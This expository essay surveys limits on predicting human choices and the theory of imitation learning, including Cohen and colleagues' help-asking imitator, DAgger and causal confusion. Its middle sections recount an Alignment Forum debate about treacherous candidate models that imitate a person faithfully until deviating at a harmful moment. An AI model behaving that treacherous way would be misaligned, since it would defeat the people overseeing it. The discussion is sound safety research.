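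These ceilings matter to AI developers, who train reward models to predict which of two answers a person will prefer and use the predictions to train chatbots. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this rate as a practical upper bound for a model trained on their choices, and concludes that its model, at 65.68%, has closed most of the gap to that bound.

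But a model may be able to match an expert more than 71.4% of the time, just as one could match the woman more often than she matched herself. If every pair has a better report, and each expert picks it with the same probability r, then r² + (1 − r)² = 0.714. That gives an r of about 0.83, so a model that always picked the better report would match an expert 83% of the time. If instead some pairs are obvious and the others are coin tosses, the ceiling is 71.4%. The true ceiling is probably between these two figures, which puts the model somewhere between 6 and 17 percentage points below it. *TripScore* (2025) makes a similar correction for people judging AI travel plans, with three possible verdicts, and turns an agreement of 0.717 into a ceiling of 0.839.

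Noise can also inflate an estimate of the ceiling. *TASTE* (2026), which had five designers compare each pair of AI-made graphics, gives a ceiling of 0.741, the average share of the five votes that went to the winning design. If the designers had all tossed coins, that share would still have averaged 0.69, because the same votes decide which design wins. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this problem by splitting the annotators of each item into two groups, estimating the ceiling from one and scoring the predictions on the other. If a model still scores above the ceiling, the paper treats that as a sign of a mistake, such as leaked test answers, rather than superhuman performance.

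Some of a reward model's errors are its own rather than a result of human disagreement. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on the same 195 pairs of coding answers, all with a clear human favourite. One picked the favourite 74% of the time and the other 57%, so the weaker model fell well short of the accuracy that was possible. On 120 pairs of mathematics answers, they scored 88% and 71%. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models' scores with human scores on 500 items. For a small Llama model, the correlation was 0.43 across all items and 0.25 on the 60% where annotators disagreed most. Noisier human scores would lower the correlation even for a perfect model, so this drop alone does not show that the models are worse at judging contested answers.

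### A competition to predict choices

If people's choices are partly regular, we should be able to compare methods of finding the regularity by testing them all on the same new data. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes an open competition of this kind, called CPC18. The data came from 926 people and 270 problems, each a choice between two options, such as a certain 10 shekels or a one-in-four chance of 50. Each person faced 30 of these problems and chose 25 times in each. After the fifth choice, they began to see what both options had paid.

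Entrants could train their models on 210 of the problems. They had to submit a working program before the organisers revealed the other 60. For each new problem, the program had to predict how often people chose the second option in each of five blocks of five choices. Twenty teams submitted a program in time.

The organisers expressed the results as an equivalent number of observations, which compares a model's predictions of how the next person will behave with predictions made by averaging the behaviour of n other people. If individuals vary around the population's true average with a variance of σ², the average of n people has an expected squared error of σ²/n. The equivalent number of observations is the n at which this error equals the model's. For the winning model it was 23.7, so you would have to watch 24 people face a new problem before their average predicted behaviour better than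 the model, which used no observations of that problem.

By the same arithmetic, the winner's error was close to the minimum. Even someone who knew the population's true average would have a squared error of σ² when predicting a single new person. The winner's error is σ² + σ²/23.7, only about 4% higher. Nearly all of its error in predicting individuals came from differences between people and from their own inconsistency, and no model that knew only the problem could have removed it.

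The winning team used gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Their input included the raw description of each problem, the predictions of a psychological theory called BEAST, and features based on that theory. BEAST, short for "best estimate and sampling tools", assumes that a person estimates the average payoff of each option and adjusts the estimate by imagining a few outcomes. Sometimes she imagines them with their true probabilities, and sometimes she treats all outcomes as equally likely or dwells on the worst. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* explains that the BEAST program simulates 4,000 such people, who differ in how many outcomes they imagine, how they imagine them, and how much random noise affects their choices.

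Theory mattered more than machine learning. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th, with an equivalent number of observations of 15.2. An entry that used theory without any machine learning came second, with 22.7, and was not significantly worse than the winner. A single entry is weak evidence about how well a model can predict from raw data alone, and 210 problems are few for a learning algorithm. But the winner's predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, so the algorithm mostly made small corrections to the theory.

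Cumulative prospect theory helped less than BEAST on the problems without feedback or hidden probabilities. BEAST had a mean squared error of 0.0100, a typical miss of ten percentage points, while the better of two versions of cumulative prospect theory had an error of 0.0198. Its equivalent number of observations was about 7, compared with 15 for BEAST. Cumulative prospect theory was 92% complete for the Zurich valuations, but those lotteries had two outcomes each. Options in CPC18 could have up to ten, and the organisers designed the set of problems to include 14 known anomalies of choice.

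### New data and new experiments

The theory remained useful even with more data. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) tested the winning model, now called BEAST-GB, on two large datasets. The model predicted choices more accurately than dozens of existing behavioural models and neural networks trained on extensive data. It also predicted choices well in experimental settings it had not seen, and did better there than direct extrapolation from the results of other experiments.

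A flexible model that does well on familiar data may have learned the habits of one group of participants or the quirks of one experiment. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) found signs of this in lottery valuations. When the training and test data came from the same group, machine-learning algorithms were slightly more accurate than economic models for most groups. When the algorithms predicted a new group, their errors varied more and could be much larger.

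Seror (2026), in *A Random Rule Model*, found the same pattern in Choices13k, a collection of thousands of choices between two lotteries. His model uses only twelve simple rules, such as comparing the most likely payoffs or avoiding the option one might regret. The features of each problem determine how much weight each rule gets. Its mean squared error was 0.0117, compared with 0.0114 for the best neural network and 0.0222 for a neural version of expected utility theory, so it closed 97% of the gap between the two networks. On data from an earlier choice competition, the simple rules still predicted well, while the best network's predictions were much worse.

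Two of the twelve rules pick the left or the right option regardless of the lotteries. Seror's model attributes about half of the choices to these two rules, which would make sense if many online participants were not paying much attention. Some of the noise in such data may come from how researchers collect it, and the same people might be easier to predict if the stakes were higher.

### Averages and individuals

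CPC18 also had a contest for predicting individuals. The organisers picked 30 participants and withheld each one's choices in five problems. Entrants could see the same person's 625 choices in other problems and other people's choices in the five. None of the twelve entries beat the organisers' simplest baseline, which ignored the personal information and predicted that each person would behave like the average.

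Averages are easier to predict than single choices because independent noise cancels out. If someone chooses an option with a probability of 0.7, a single choice is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.46. The average of 100 independent choices has a standard deviation of 0.046. A model that uses the correct probability will be close to the average nearly every time, but it will still be wrong about three single choices in ten. With enough people, the noise in the average nearly disappears. In the games that Fudenberg and colleagues studied, the irreducible error for predicting the most common move would be zero.

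A group average also doesn't show where the variation comes from. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) points out that the rate at which people choose an option reflects variability both within and between people. A rate of 70% could mean that 70 people in 100 always choose the option and 30 never do, or that everybody chooses it seven times in ten. In the first case, seeing a person choose once would be enough to predict her choices perfectly, while in the second, knowing her past choices would not help at all.

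Real people seem to be somewhere in between. The three groups in the Zurich experiment show that some differences between individuals are stable enough to be useful. In *How Many Mechanisms?*, Seror (2026) measured how far a few simple rules could account for the choices of each of 686 CPC18 participants. For 53% of them, the choices were significantly more concentrated on a few rules than BEAST would predict. On a scale from 0 to 1, though, the concentration averaged only 0.028 above the level of about 0.52 that two rules, always picking the left option and always picking the right, would produce on their own. The 53% may also be too high, because when Seror allowed for chance in which problems people faced, the corresponding figure for prospect theory fell from 62% to 23%. Individuals probably have habits that a model of the population misses, but the entrants to CPC18 could not use them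 to make better predictions.

Averaging removes only the noise that people do not share. The individual quirks of thirty oil analysts largely cancel out in their mean forecast, but the effect of news they all read, such as the closing of the Strait of Hormuz, does not. A model without that news would have missed their average by about as much as it missed each analyst's forecast.

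## Why an imitator need not model the world

A model of the oil analysts needs the news they read as input, but does not have to predict it. Likewise, a system trained to imitate a person can take in events as they happen. A system that plans has to estimate beforehand how the world would respond to each action it might take.

### Policy and environment

Suppose that an agent and its environment take turns. At step t the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment returns an observation o_t. Write h_t for everything that happened before step t, π for the agent's policy, and μ for the rule that gives the probability of each observation. The probability of a whole history is then

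P(history) = Π π(a_t | h_t) × Π μ(o_t | h_t, a_t),

where each Π multiplies over all the steps. If the agent is an oil analyst, the first product contains the probabilities of her forecasts, given what she had read by then. The second contains the probabilities of the wars and prices she read about. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log P(history) = Σ log π(a_t | h_t) + Σ log μ(o_t | h_t, a_t).

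Behaviour cloning trains an imitator by ordinary supervised learning on recorded pairs of situation and action. It adjusts an estimated policy, π̂, to maximise the first sum. The second sum does not contain π̂, so it is the same for every candidate policy and the learner can ignore it. The same π̂ fits the analyst best whether the war was a one-in-a-thousand accident or nearly certain.

Developers do something similar when they fine-tune a chatbot on pairs of prompts and answers, since they fit the probability of the answer given the prompt. The earlier training on ordinary text mixes human behaviour with facts about the world. An article about oil, for example, contains prices as well as analysts' opinions, and the model has to predict both.

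When the imitator runs, the real environment supplies the second product itself. We can compare the probability of a history under the imitator with its probability under the person by dividing one by the other. The environment's terms cancel, which leaves

Π π̂(a_t | h_t) / π(a_t | h_t).

If the imitator's policy matches the person's at every step, events unfold with the same probabilities as if the person had been acting, and nobody has to model the world. But small mismatches can multiply. If the imitator gives each action in a 1,000-step history 1.01 times the right probability, that history becomes about 21,000 times too likely. An early mistake can also lead the imitator into situations that the person never faced.

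The cancellation also requires the record to contain whatever the person knew about the environment. Suppose a doctor gives a drug to 30% of the patients with a certain chart, choosing those whose breath smells of acetone, but nobody records the smell. An imitator trained on the charts could give the drug to exactly 30% of these patients and still choose the wrong ones.

A planner chooses actions by their expected results. For each action, it has to add up the values of everything that might follow, weighted by probability:

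value(h, a) = Σ μ̂(o | h, a) × value(h, a, o),

where the sum runs over the possible observations o. This requires an estimate of the environment, μ̂. It also requires a policy, because the value of a situation depends on what the planner will do next. The estimate must cover actions that nobody has ever taken, and errors there are dangerous: if the planner greatly overrates one disastrous action, that is the action it will choose.

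An agent could instead learn the effects of its actions by trying them, but some mistakes cannot be undone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2025) calls this approach hopeless where catastrophe is possible, since "any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster". The paper's agent can ask a mentor what to do.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

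In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Michael Cohen (not the Cohen who studied fund managers), Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed an imitator that also asks for help. Earlier guarantees about imitation covered only environments that restart, as if a driver got a new car after every crash. Cohen and his co-authors wanted a guarantee that holds without restarts.

The imitator starts with a list of candidate policies for the demonstrator, the person it is meant to copy. The list can be infinite, as long as one could number its members. For example, it could contain every computer program that outputs a policy. Each candidate has a prior weight, which is its probability before any evidence, and the weights add up to 1.

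Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1, which gives the posterior. Observations affect the posterior only as part of the situation in which the demonstrator acted, so a candidate gains no weight by predicting them.

The imitator then ranks the candidates by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it. The designer chooses α, which is a small number. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. With α at 0.1, the imitator keeps only the top two, because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98, the sum of the first three weights. With α at 0.05, it keeps the third as well.

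For each possible action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any of the remaining candidates gives it. Here is how that might work for an analyst's next forecast with two candidates left:

| | Raise | Hold | Cut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Candidate B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Lowest | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The imitator raises the forecast with a probability of 0.5, holds it with 0.2 and cuts it with 0.1. With the remaining 0.2, it asks the analyst to make the forecast herself and learns from what she does. If the smaller α had added a third candidate with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the lowest probabilities for the three actions would have added up to only 0.3, and the imitator would have asked 70% of the time. A smaller α therefore makes the imitator more cautious, but the analyst has to step in more often.

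The imitator asks a question when the candidates disagree about the probabilities, not merely because the behaviour is random. If every serious candidate gives the analyst a 70% chance of raising her forecast, the imitator raises it 70% of the time without asking, even though nobody could have predicted her choice on that occasion. Irreducible error limits predictions of her choices, but it does not stop a machine from acting as she does, because the machine only has to get the probabilities right.

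Taking the lowest probability makes the imitator safe, and this is easy to check. Suppose the true policy π is among the serious candidates, and the imitator asks the person with probability θ. The probability that it takes an action a on its own is at most the true probability, π(a). When it asks, the person chooses the action, which adds θ × π(a). The total is at most (1 + θ) π(a), so the imitator never takes an action that the person would never take. Other actions can become slightly too likely, by a factor that approaches 1 as the imitator asks less often.

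### What the theorems guarantee

The main assumption is realizability, which here means that the demonstrator's true policy is among the candidates. Neither the environment nor the demonstrator has to be simple or stay the same over time. The true policy always remains among the serious candidates with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. The designer therefore has to set α well below w, which she can only guess.

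Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is finite. The imitator may never stop asking, but it asks less and less often. As long as the true policy stays among the serious candidates, the imitator's own probabilities also converge to the person's. In their last theorem, they prove that an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the person in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. This result applies only if the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. A client who behaves differently on learning that a machine wrote the report would violate this condition.

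The test case for the design is an invented travel agent with three fussy clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the agent answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, she says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. There are 12 of these unknown probabilities, each with three possible values, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 candidate policies. A client leaves if he finds strong evidence that someone is using the wrong probabilities, and leaves at once if a feature he always wants is missing.

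In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Requests arrived on about 12,288 steps per run, and the imitator asked for help with about 4% of them. On the other steps, every candidate predicted that the agent would do nothing. After 1,000 steps of one run, the leading candidate gave one set of answers a probability of 22%, but the serious candidates ranged from 11% to 44%, so the imitator used the lowest figure, 11%. The imitator had no model of what makes clients leave, and kept them because the agent would have.

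The example is easy by design, since the true policy is on the list and requests arrive at random regardless of earlier recommendations. The theorems don't explain much of the success either. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, as in these runs, and equal prior weights, the upper bound on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, far above 32,768, the most the sum could reach in 32,768 steps. The guarantee that the true policy stays among the serious candidates is much stronger, with a failure probability of at most about five in a billion.

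### Fitting a person inside a computer

Realizability is easier to assume for a person than for the world. A computer with an exact model of the whole world would have to model itself, including that model, using only a small part of the world's matter. A person is a limited object outside the computer. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post on the AI Alignment Forum, michaelcohen wrote that "the imitator can just be bigger than the demonstrator that it's modeling".

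He did not rule out modelling the world in theory. A learner could model everything outside its own computer, as long as the computer's walls do not break, and so would not be part of what it was modelling. This removes the circularity, but the rest of the world is still far larger than the computer, and it includes the person.

Room for a person is also necessary but not sufficient. The right program must be on the list, with enough prior weight for the imitator to find it from a practical amount of data. People may be too complex for that. Cohen and colleagues concede that a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person.

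Plaut and colleagues' guarantees also depend on how hard the mentor's policy is to learn. They show that, in general, an agent must either keep asking the mentor for help at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that a machine could learn in the ordinary setting, where there is no risk of catastrophe, their agent can ask less and less often while its losses relative to the best policy shrink towards zero. The agent must apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, but it does not need a full model of the world.

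### How many questions the imitator must ask

Under Cohen's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that the imitator might need an impossible number of answers. Suppose there are N candidates, one of which is right, and N decisions. At one decision, unknown in advance, all the wrong candidates select the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, one wrong candidate labels the correct action catastrophic, and the rest are right. The imitator cannot distinguish the false alarms from the real danger, so it has to request an answer at every decision. If all N candidates start with equal weight, the number of requests is about 1 divided by the right candidate's prior weight. Christiano thought that for a real person this weight was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

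Cohen agreed that his method could do no better in such a case, and said that the limit he had proved was worse. But he thought the case "pretty preposterous" as a picture of real life. At least half of the wrong candidates would probably mispredict the first paragraph, and half of the rest the next one, rather than making one mistake each in turn. If each answer removes half of the wrong candidates, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. On Christiano's figure, that would still take about 10¹⁴ halvings, though one long answer can provide many of them.

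The candidates that survive this stage are more worrying, because some may predict the person correctly until a moment when a wrong prediction would do great harm. A program might do this if it were a planner with its own aims, and ruling out such programs is the "inner alignment problem" of the post's title. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, sketched a way to limit how many questions they make the imitator ask. Suppose that there are two possible actions, that each candidate predicts one of them with certainty, and that the harmful candidates have a total prior weight of at most ε. The true policy has a weight of at least δ, and the imitator discards every candidate with less. It adds up the prior weights of the surviving candidates on each side and acts only if one side leads by more than ε or the other side has no candidates left. Otherwise it asks. The harmful candidates have too little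 weight to create such a lead by themselves.

At first, each question removes about half of the remaining weight, so it takes about log(1/ε) questions to bring that weight down to around ε. After that, each question removes at least one candidate, and each candidate weighs at least δ, so at most about ε/δ more questions are needed. If ε were one in a million and δ one in a hundred million, the total would be about 120 questions (20 and then 100), compared with a hundred million in Christiano's worst case.

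Christiano accepted that this settled the matter for people who act predictably and learners that apply Bayes' rule exactly, and expected a similar result with ε²/δ² for people who act at random. But he feared that ε/δ could be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits to write down, the true model could easily be 100 bits longer than a treacherous one. Cohen expected the treacherous model to be longer, because it has to work out what the person would do and also decide when to deviate. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, since a short program may generate a long one and run it. Both were guessing about the actual lengths, and the number of questions depends heavily on who is right.

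Neural networks do not keep a long list of weighted candidates, and training usually produces only one network. A commenter on the post worried that even several networks, if trained in similar ways, would make the same mistakes. They might then all agree on a wrong action, so the imitator would not ask for help. Cohen replied that he claimed a solution only in theory, for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

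### When no candidate is exactly right

Cohen debated realizability with Abram Demski under Demski's post *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (abramdemski, 2021). Suppose the imitator is copying Sally, who loves butter and is allergic to flowers, and no candidate captures both facts. One honest candidate ranks higher when butter matters, and another when flowers do. Demski saw no reason why either should always stay near the top of the ranking. If both dropped out at once, only treacherous candidates might be left. Cohen replied that the treacherous candidates would be just as limited, so the balance between honest and treacherous ones should stay much the same. He also thought that an intelligent learner would soon combine the two partial candidates into a better one. That seems plausible for butter and flowers, but it is not a proof, and his theorems do not cover this case.

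Kosoy hoped to drop the realizability assumption with her own theory, infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis may describe only the parts of reality that the learner has the resources to model. Christiano was unsure that this would work. Kosoy also suggested training a neural network on a wide range of invented environments until it learned to abstain when unsure. If the real environment came from the same distribution, the network could not tell training from use, and its good behaviour should carry over. Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", objected that any competitive system would have access to internet text and could tell the difference. Kosoy replied that this was an objection to realizability, not to neural networks. Hubinger agreed, but seriously doubted that realizability would hold in practice. Kosoy's training proposal assumes realizability for everything the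 network will observe, which is a stronger assumption than Cohen's, which covers only one person.

Other researchers have dropped realizability but accepted different limitations. According to Cohen and colleagues, a method that Ross and others published in 2011 does not need the true policy to be among the candidates, but it does need an environment that restarts and a limit on how bad any mistake can be. Li and Zhang, in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, also study imitators whose candidates may all be wrong. They look for methods with low regret, which means doing little worse over time than the best candidate. Such a method can still imitate the person poorly if the best candidate does.

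### The knowledge that a person carries

Even with the factorisation, an imitator's policy has to include some modelling of the world. An analyst raises her forecast when the strait closes because she knows that tankers pass through it. An imitator has to reproduce the effects of that knowledge, and to respond correctly to a closure unlike any in its data, it may need something like the knowledge itself.

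The imitator needs the analyst's beliefs about oil, including the false ones, but only as far as they affect what she does in situations she will really face. An imitator may therefore need to know very little about the world. Einhorn's doctors rated biopsy slides, and their ratings barely predicted survival. An imitator of those doctors would have to recognise the same features on the slides but would not need to know anything about survival. A planner trying to prolong the patients' lives, however, would need to know what the doctors had got wrong.

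Tools further reduce how much the imitator has to model. If the analyst looks up stock levels in a database, the figures are observations, and the imitator can look them up too. It has to learn when she consults the database and what she does with the figures.

Modelling a person instead of the world saves less effort when the person understands the world very well. The easiest way to predict a good engineer's answer to a new problem may be to solve the problem. Predicting a skilled negotiator may require a model of the people across the table, or at least of what she thinks of them. In such cases, modelling the person could be nearly as hard as modelling the part of the world she understands, though that part is still much smaller than the whole world.

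### Predicting behaviour without knowing the goal

An imitator does not have to know what a person wants, either, and even a perfect model of her behaviour would not reveal it. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and how the environment works. The observer tries to explain what she does as the product of a reward function, which scores how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes.

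Any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the observed policy. Watching the person for longer cannot help, since this holds even when the observer already knows everything the person would do.

One might hope to rule out such silly explanations by preferring simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and reward function together, and find three degenerate explanations that are about as simple as any can be:

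- The person values nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She values doing exactly what she does, and her planner always takes the most rewarding action available.
- She hates doing exactly what she does, and her planner always takes the least rewarding action.

A sensible account of an analyst, in which she wants to be accurate but is overconfident, would probably be more complicated than these. Reversing her goal gives an account of nearly the same length, in which she wants to be inaccurate but is bad at it. All of these accounts predict the same forecasts. The argument depends on the programming language used to measure length. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account was the shortest, but Mindermann and Armstrong argue that it would not be the shortest in any reasonable language.

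People often judge each other's goals in similar ways. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, and that a machine would need such assumptions too. It could not learn them from behaviour alone, which they compare to Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. An imitator does not need these assumptions as long as it only has to do what the person would have done. A developer who wants a machine to pursue the analyst's goals better than she does needs them, because without them the machine could infer the opposite goals and work to make her forecasts worse.

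## How an imitator's errors lead it into unfamiliar situations

An imitator can ignore its environment in training, but once it starts acting, its actions affect what it observes next. One wrong action can lead to a situation that the demonstrator never faced. The imitator has no examples of what to do there, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a program trained to play Super Mario Bros. by imitation. The demonstrator always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The imitator sometimes ended up pressed against an obstacle and often stayed there, since no example showed how to get free. Further demonstrations didn't help, because the demonstrator never got stuck. This difference between the situations in the training examples and those the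 imitator meets is called covariate shift, and here the imitator's own actions caused it.

### Why errors can grow with the square of the time

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the damage such errors can do. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. Let ε_t be the probability that the imitator's action at step t differs from the demonstrator's, in the situations the demonstrator reaches. Let ε be the average of these probabilities, so they add up to Tε.

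Until its first wrong action, the imitator is in the same situations as the demonstrator and pays the same costs. The probability that it has gone wrong by step t is at most ε₁ + … + ε_t, which is never more than Tε. After going wrong, it may pay up to 1 extra at every step. The expected extra cost of any one step is therefore at most Tε, and over all T steps

extra cost ≤ T × Tε = T²ε.

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 10. If each error affected only one step, the expected number of affected steps would be just 0.1. Doubling the length of the task raises the bound to 40 and the expected number to 0.2.

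The expected extra cost reaches 10 only if the imitator makes all its errors at the first step, in one run out of ten, and then incurs the full cost for the rest of the run. If errors were equally likely at every step and the first one ruined everything after it, the expected extra cost would be about 4.9. In many tasks it is lower still, because mistakes can be corrected. Ross and his co-authors write u for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. In driving, u is small if a wrong action only makes the car drift towards the kerb, since the driver can steer back, but large if it can send the car over a cliff. The bound then becomes uTε, but here ε has to be the error rate in the situations that the imitator reaches, which ordinary demonstrations do not measure.

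### Asking about the situations the imitator reaches

DAgger, short for "Dataset Aggregation", is Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method for collecting the missing examples. It works in rounds:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the learner fits a first policy to the record.
2. This policy performs the task, and the learner records every situation it reaches.
3. The demonstrator states what she would have done in each of those situations.
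4. The learner adds her answers to all the earlier examples and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
5. The learner repeats steps 2 to 4 and finally keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

In theory, the number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to uT. One of the policies then has an extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected. This rate may well be higher than the original ε, because one policy now has to handle the bad situations that earlier policies reached as well as normal play.

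DAgger worked well in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A person steered for the first lap, which gave about 1,000 examples. With ordinary behaviour cloning, the kart kept falling off the track however many laps were used for training, because the person's laps were all much alike. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. Compounding errors matter less in a task such as reading handwriting, where a wrong guess at one letter affects only the guess at the next. Using DAgger on that task, Ross and colleagues raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%.

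The kart needed about 15,000 answers from a person. The Mario experiment used 5,000 examples in each of 20 rounds, but these were easy to get because the demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. A human demonstrator has to say what she would do while something else is in control, and somebody has to let an unfinished policy act, which is harmless in a game but dangerous on a motorway. DAgger also needs an answer for every situation, whereas Cohen and colleagues' imitator requests one only when its candidates differ.

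### When demonstrations alone are enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that behaviour cloning can avoid much of this trouble without asking the demonstrator any questions. The older analysis counted wrong actions. With n demonstrations and a finite set Π of candidate policies, it put the error rate per step at about log|Π|/n, however long each demonstration was, and then multiplied that rate to account for compounding. The paper instead analysed the log loss, which developers of language models already use. Adding up the log loss over a run scores the run as a whole, so a longer run can provide more evidence against a wrong candidate.

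Their proof looks at the probability that the imitator departs from the demonstrator at any point in a run. This probability is the same whichever of them is in control, since both have been in identical situations up to the first departure. It therefore makes no difference that the training data contain only the demonstrator's situations. If R is the largest total reward that a run can earn, then with probability at least 1 − δ

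lost reward ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ at 5%, the imitator loses at most 0.85% of R, whether a run has 100 steps or 100,000. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T, so this maximum loss grows in proportion to T, not T². Ross and Bagnell's arithmetic is still correct for a given ε, but the new result shows that demonstrations reduce the chance of any departure faster than the older analysis assumed.

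The guarantee has three main conditions:

- The demonstrator's true policy is among the candidates, which is realizability again.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step. If the learner needs a separate rule for each step, log|Π| grows with T and so does the loss.
- The demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. With a demonstrator who acts partly at random, the loss can shrink only with the square root of n, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed again grows with T² when every step earns a reward.

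People probably violate the first condition and certainly violate the third. Foster and colleagues also note that if every candidate is slightly wrong, the bound can again include the horizon, depending on how one measures the error. Their experiments met the first condition by design, because the demonstrators were neural networks and the imitators had the same architecture. The loss did not grow with the length of the run for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, but it did for a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings require a more complicated rule.

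Under these assumptions, no method of questioning the demonstrator can improve on the guarantee for every set of candidates. Questioning can still help greatly in particular cases. Foster and his co-authors constructed one in which the demonstrator's first action is very hard to imitate but the second can correct any mistake, so a learner that asks questions needs to master only the second.

### When actions are continuous

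An imitator can match words or button presses exactly, so with those actions it makes sense to ask whether it ever departs from the demonstrator. A steering angle can take any value, so an imitator will almost never match it exactly and will depart at the first step of nearly every run. Its performance then depends on whether these small errors die out or grow.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially even in a system that looks safe. In their examples, disturbances fade quickly if nobody acts, and also fade when the expert is in control. Yet for any learning method that produces a smooth, deterministic policy, there is a problem where the imitator's error when it acts for T steps is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's data,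 up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two machines that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each has its own expert, whose corrections steady that machine but would destabilise the other. Imitating either expert is a little like learning to steer a boat from records that do not show whether it has a wheel or a tiller. Doing nothing would be safe, since both machines settle by themselves, but it would not imitate the expert. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing and acting at random both eventually led to smaller errors than any learned policy.

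A learner that knew how the machine responds could consider only policies that keep the machine stable, and so avoid the exponential growth in errors. This qualifies the argument that an imitator need not model the world, because without a model it may not be able to tell which of its small errors will matter.

Simchowitz and colleagues found that two other techniques reduced the errors in their simulation. In one, called action chunking, the imitator commits to several actions at a time. The other, used by diffusion policies, is a kind of randomness that varies with the situation. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also prevent the problem, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines both chunking and wider data as remedies. However, if the machine may be unstable when left alone, no method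 that learns only from an expert's demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in errors. All of these results concern the worst case. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, but its losses did not grow with time.

### Copying the wrong cause

An imitator can predict the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly and still act badly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the network learns to brake only when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never brakes and runs into a pedestrian. If the dashboard is covered during training, the network has to rely on the view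 of the road and learns to drive well.

Held-out data from the same driver would not reveal the mistake, because the light and the braking always go together when she drives. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with driving in a realistic video game, in which one imitator was given the car's recent path and another was not. The first predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of error) of 0.83 against 0.99. When the imitators drove, the first went little more than half as far as the second and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the counts varied a great deal.

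The simplest model of the oil analysts, which repeats their last forecast, has the same defect. It did well in quiet months only because it received the analysts' real last forecast each time. If it replaced the analysts, it would receive its own last forecast and repeat that number for ever, even if a war broke out. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. A similar fault can keep a driving program stationary, because stopped cars in its training data usually stay stopped for a while.

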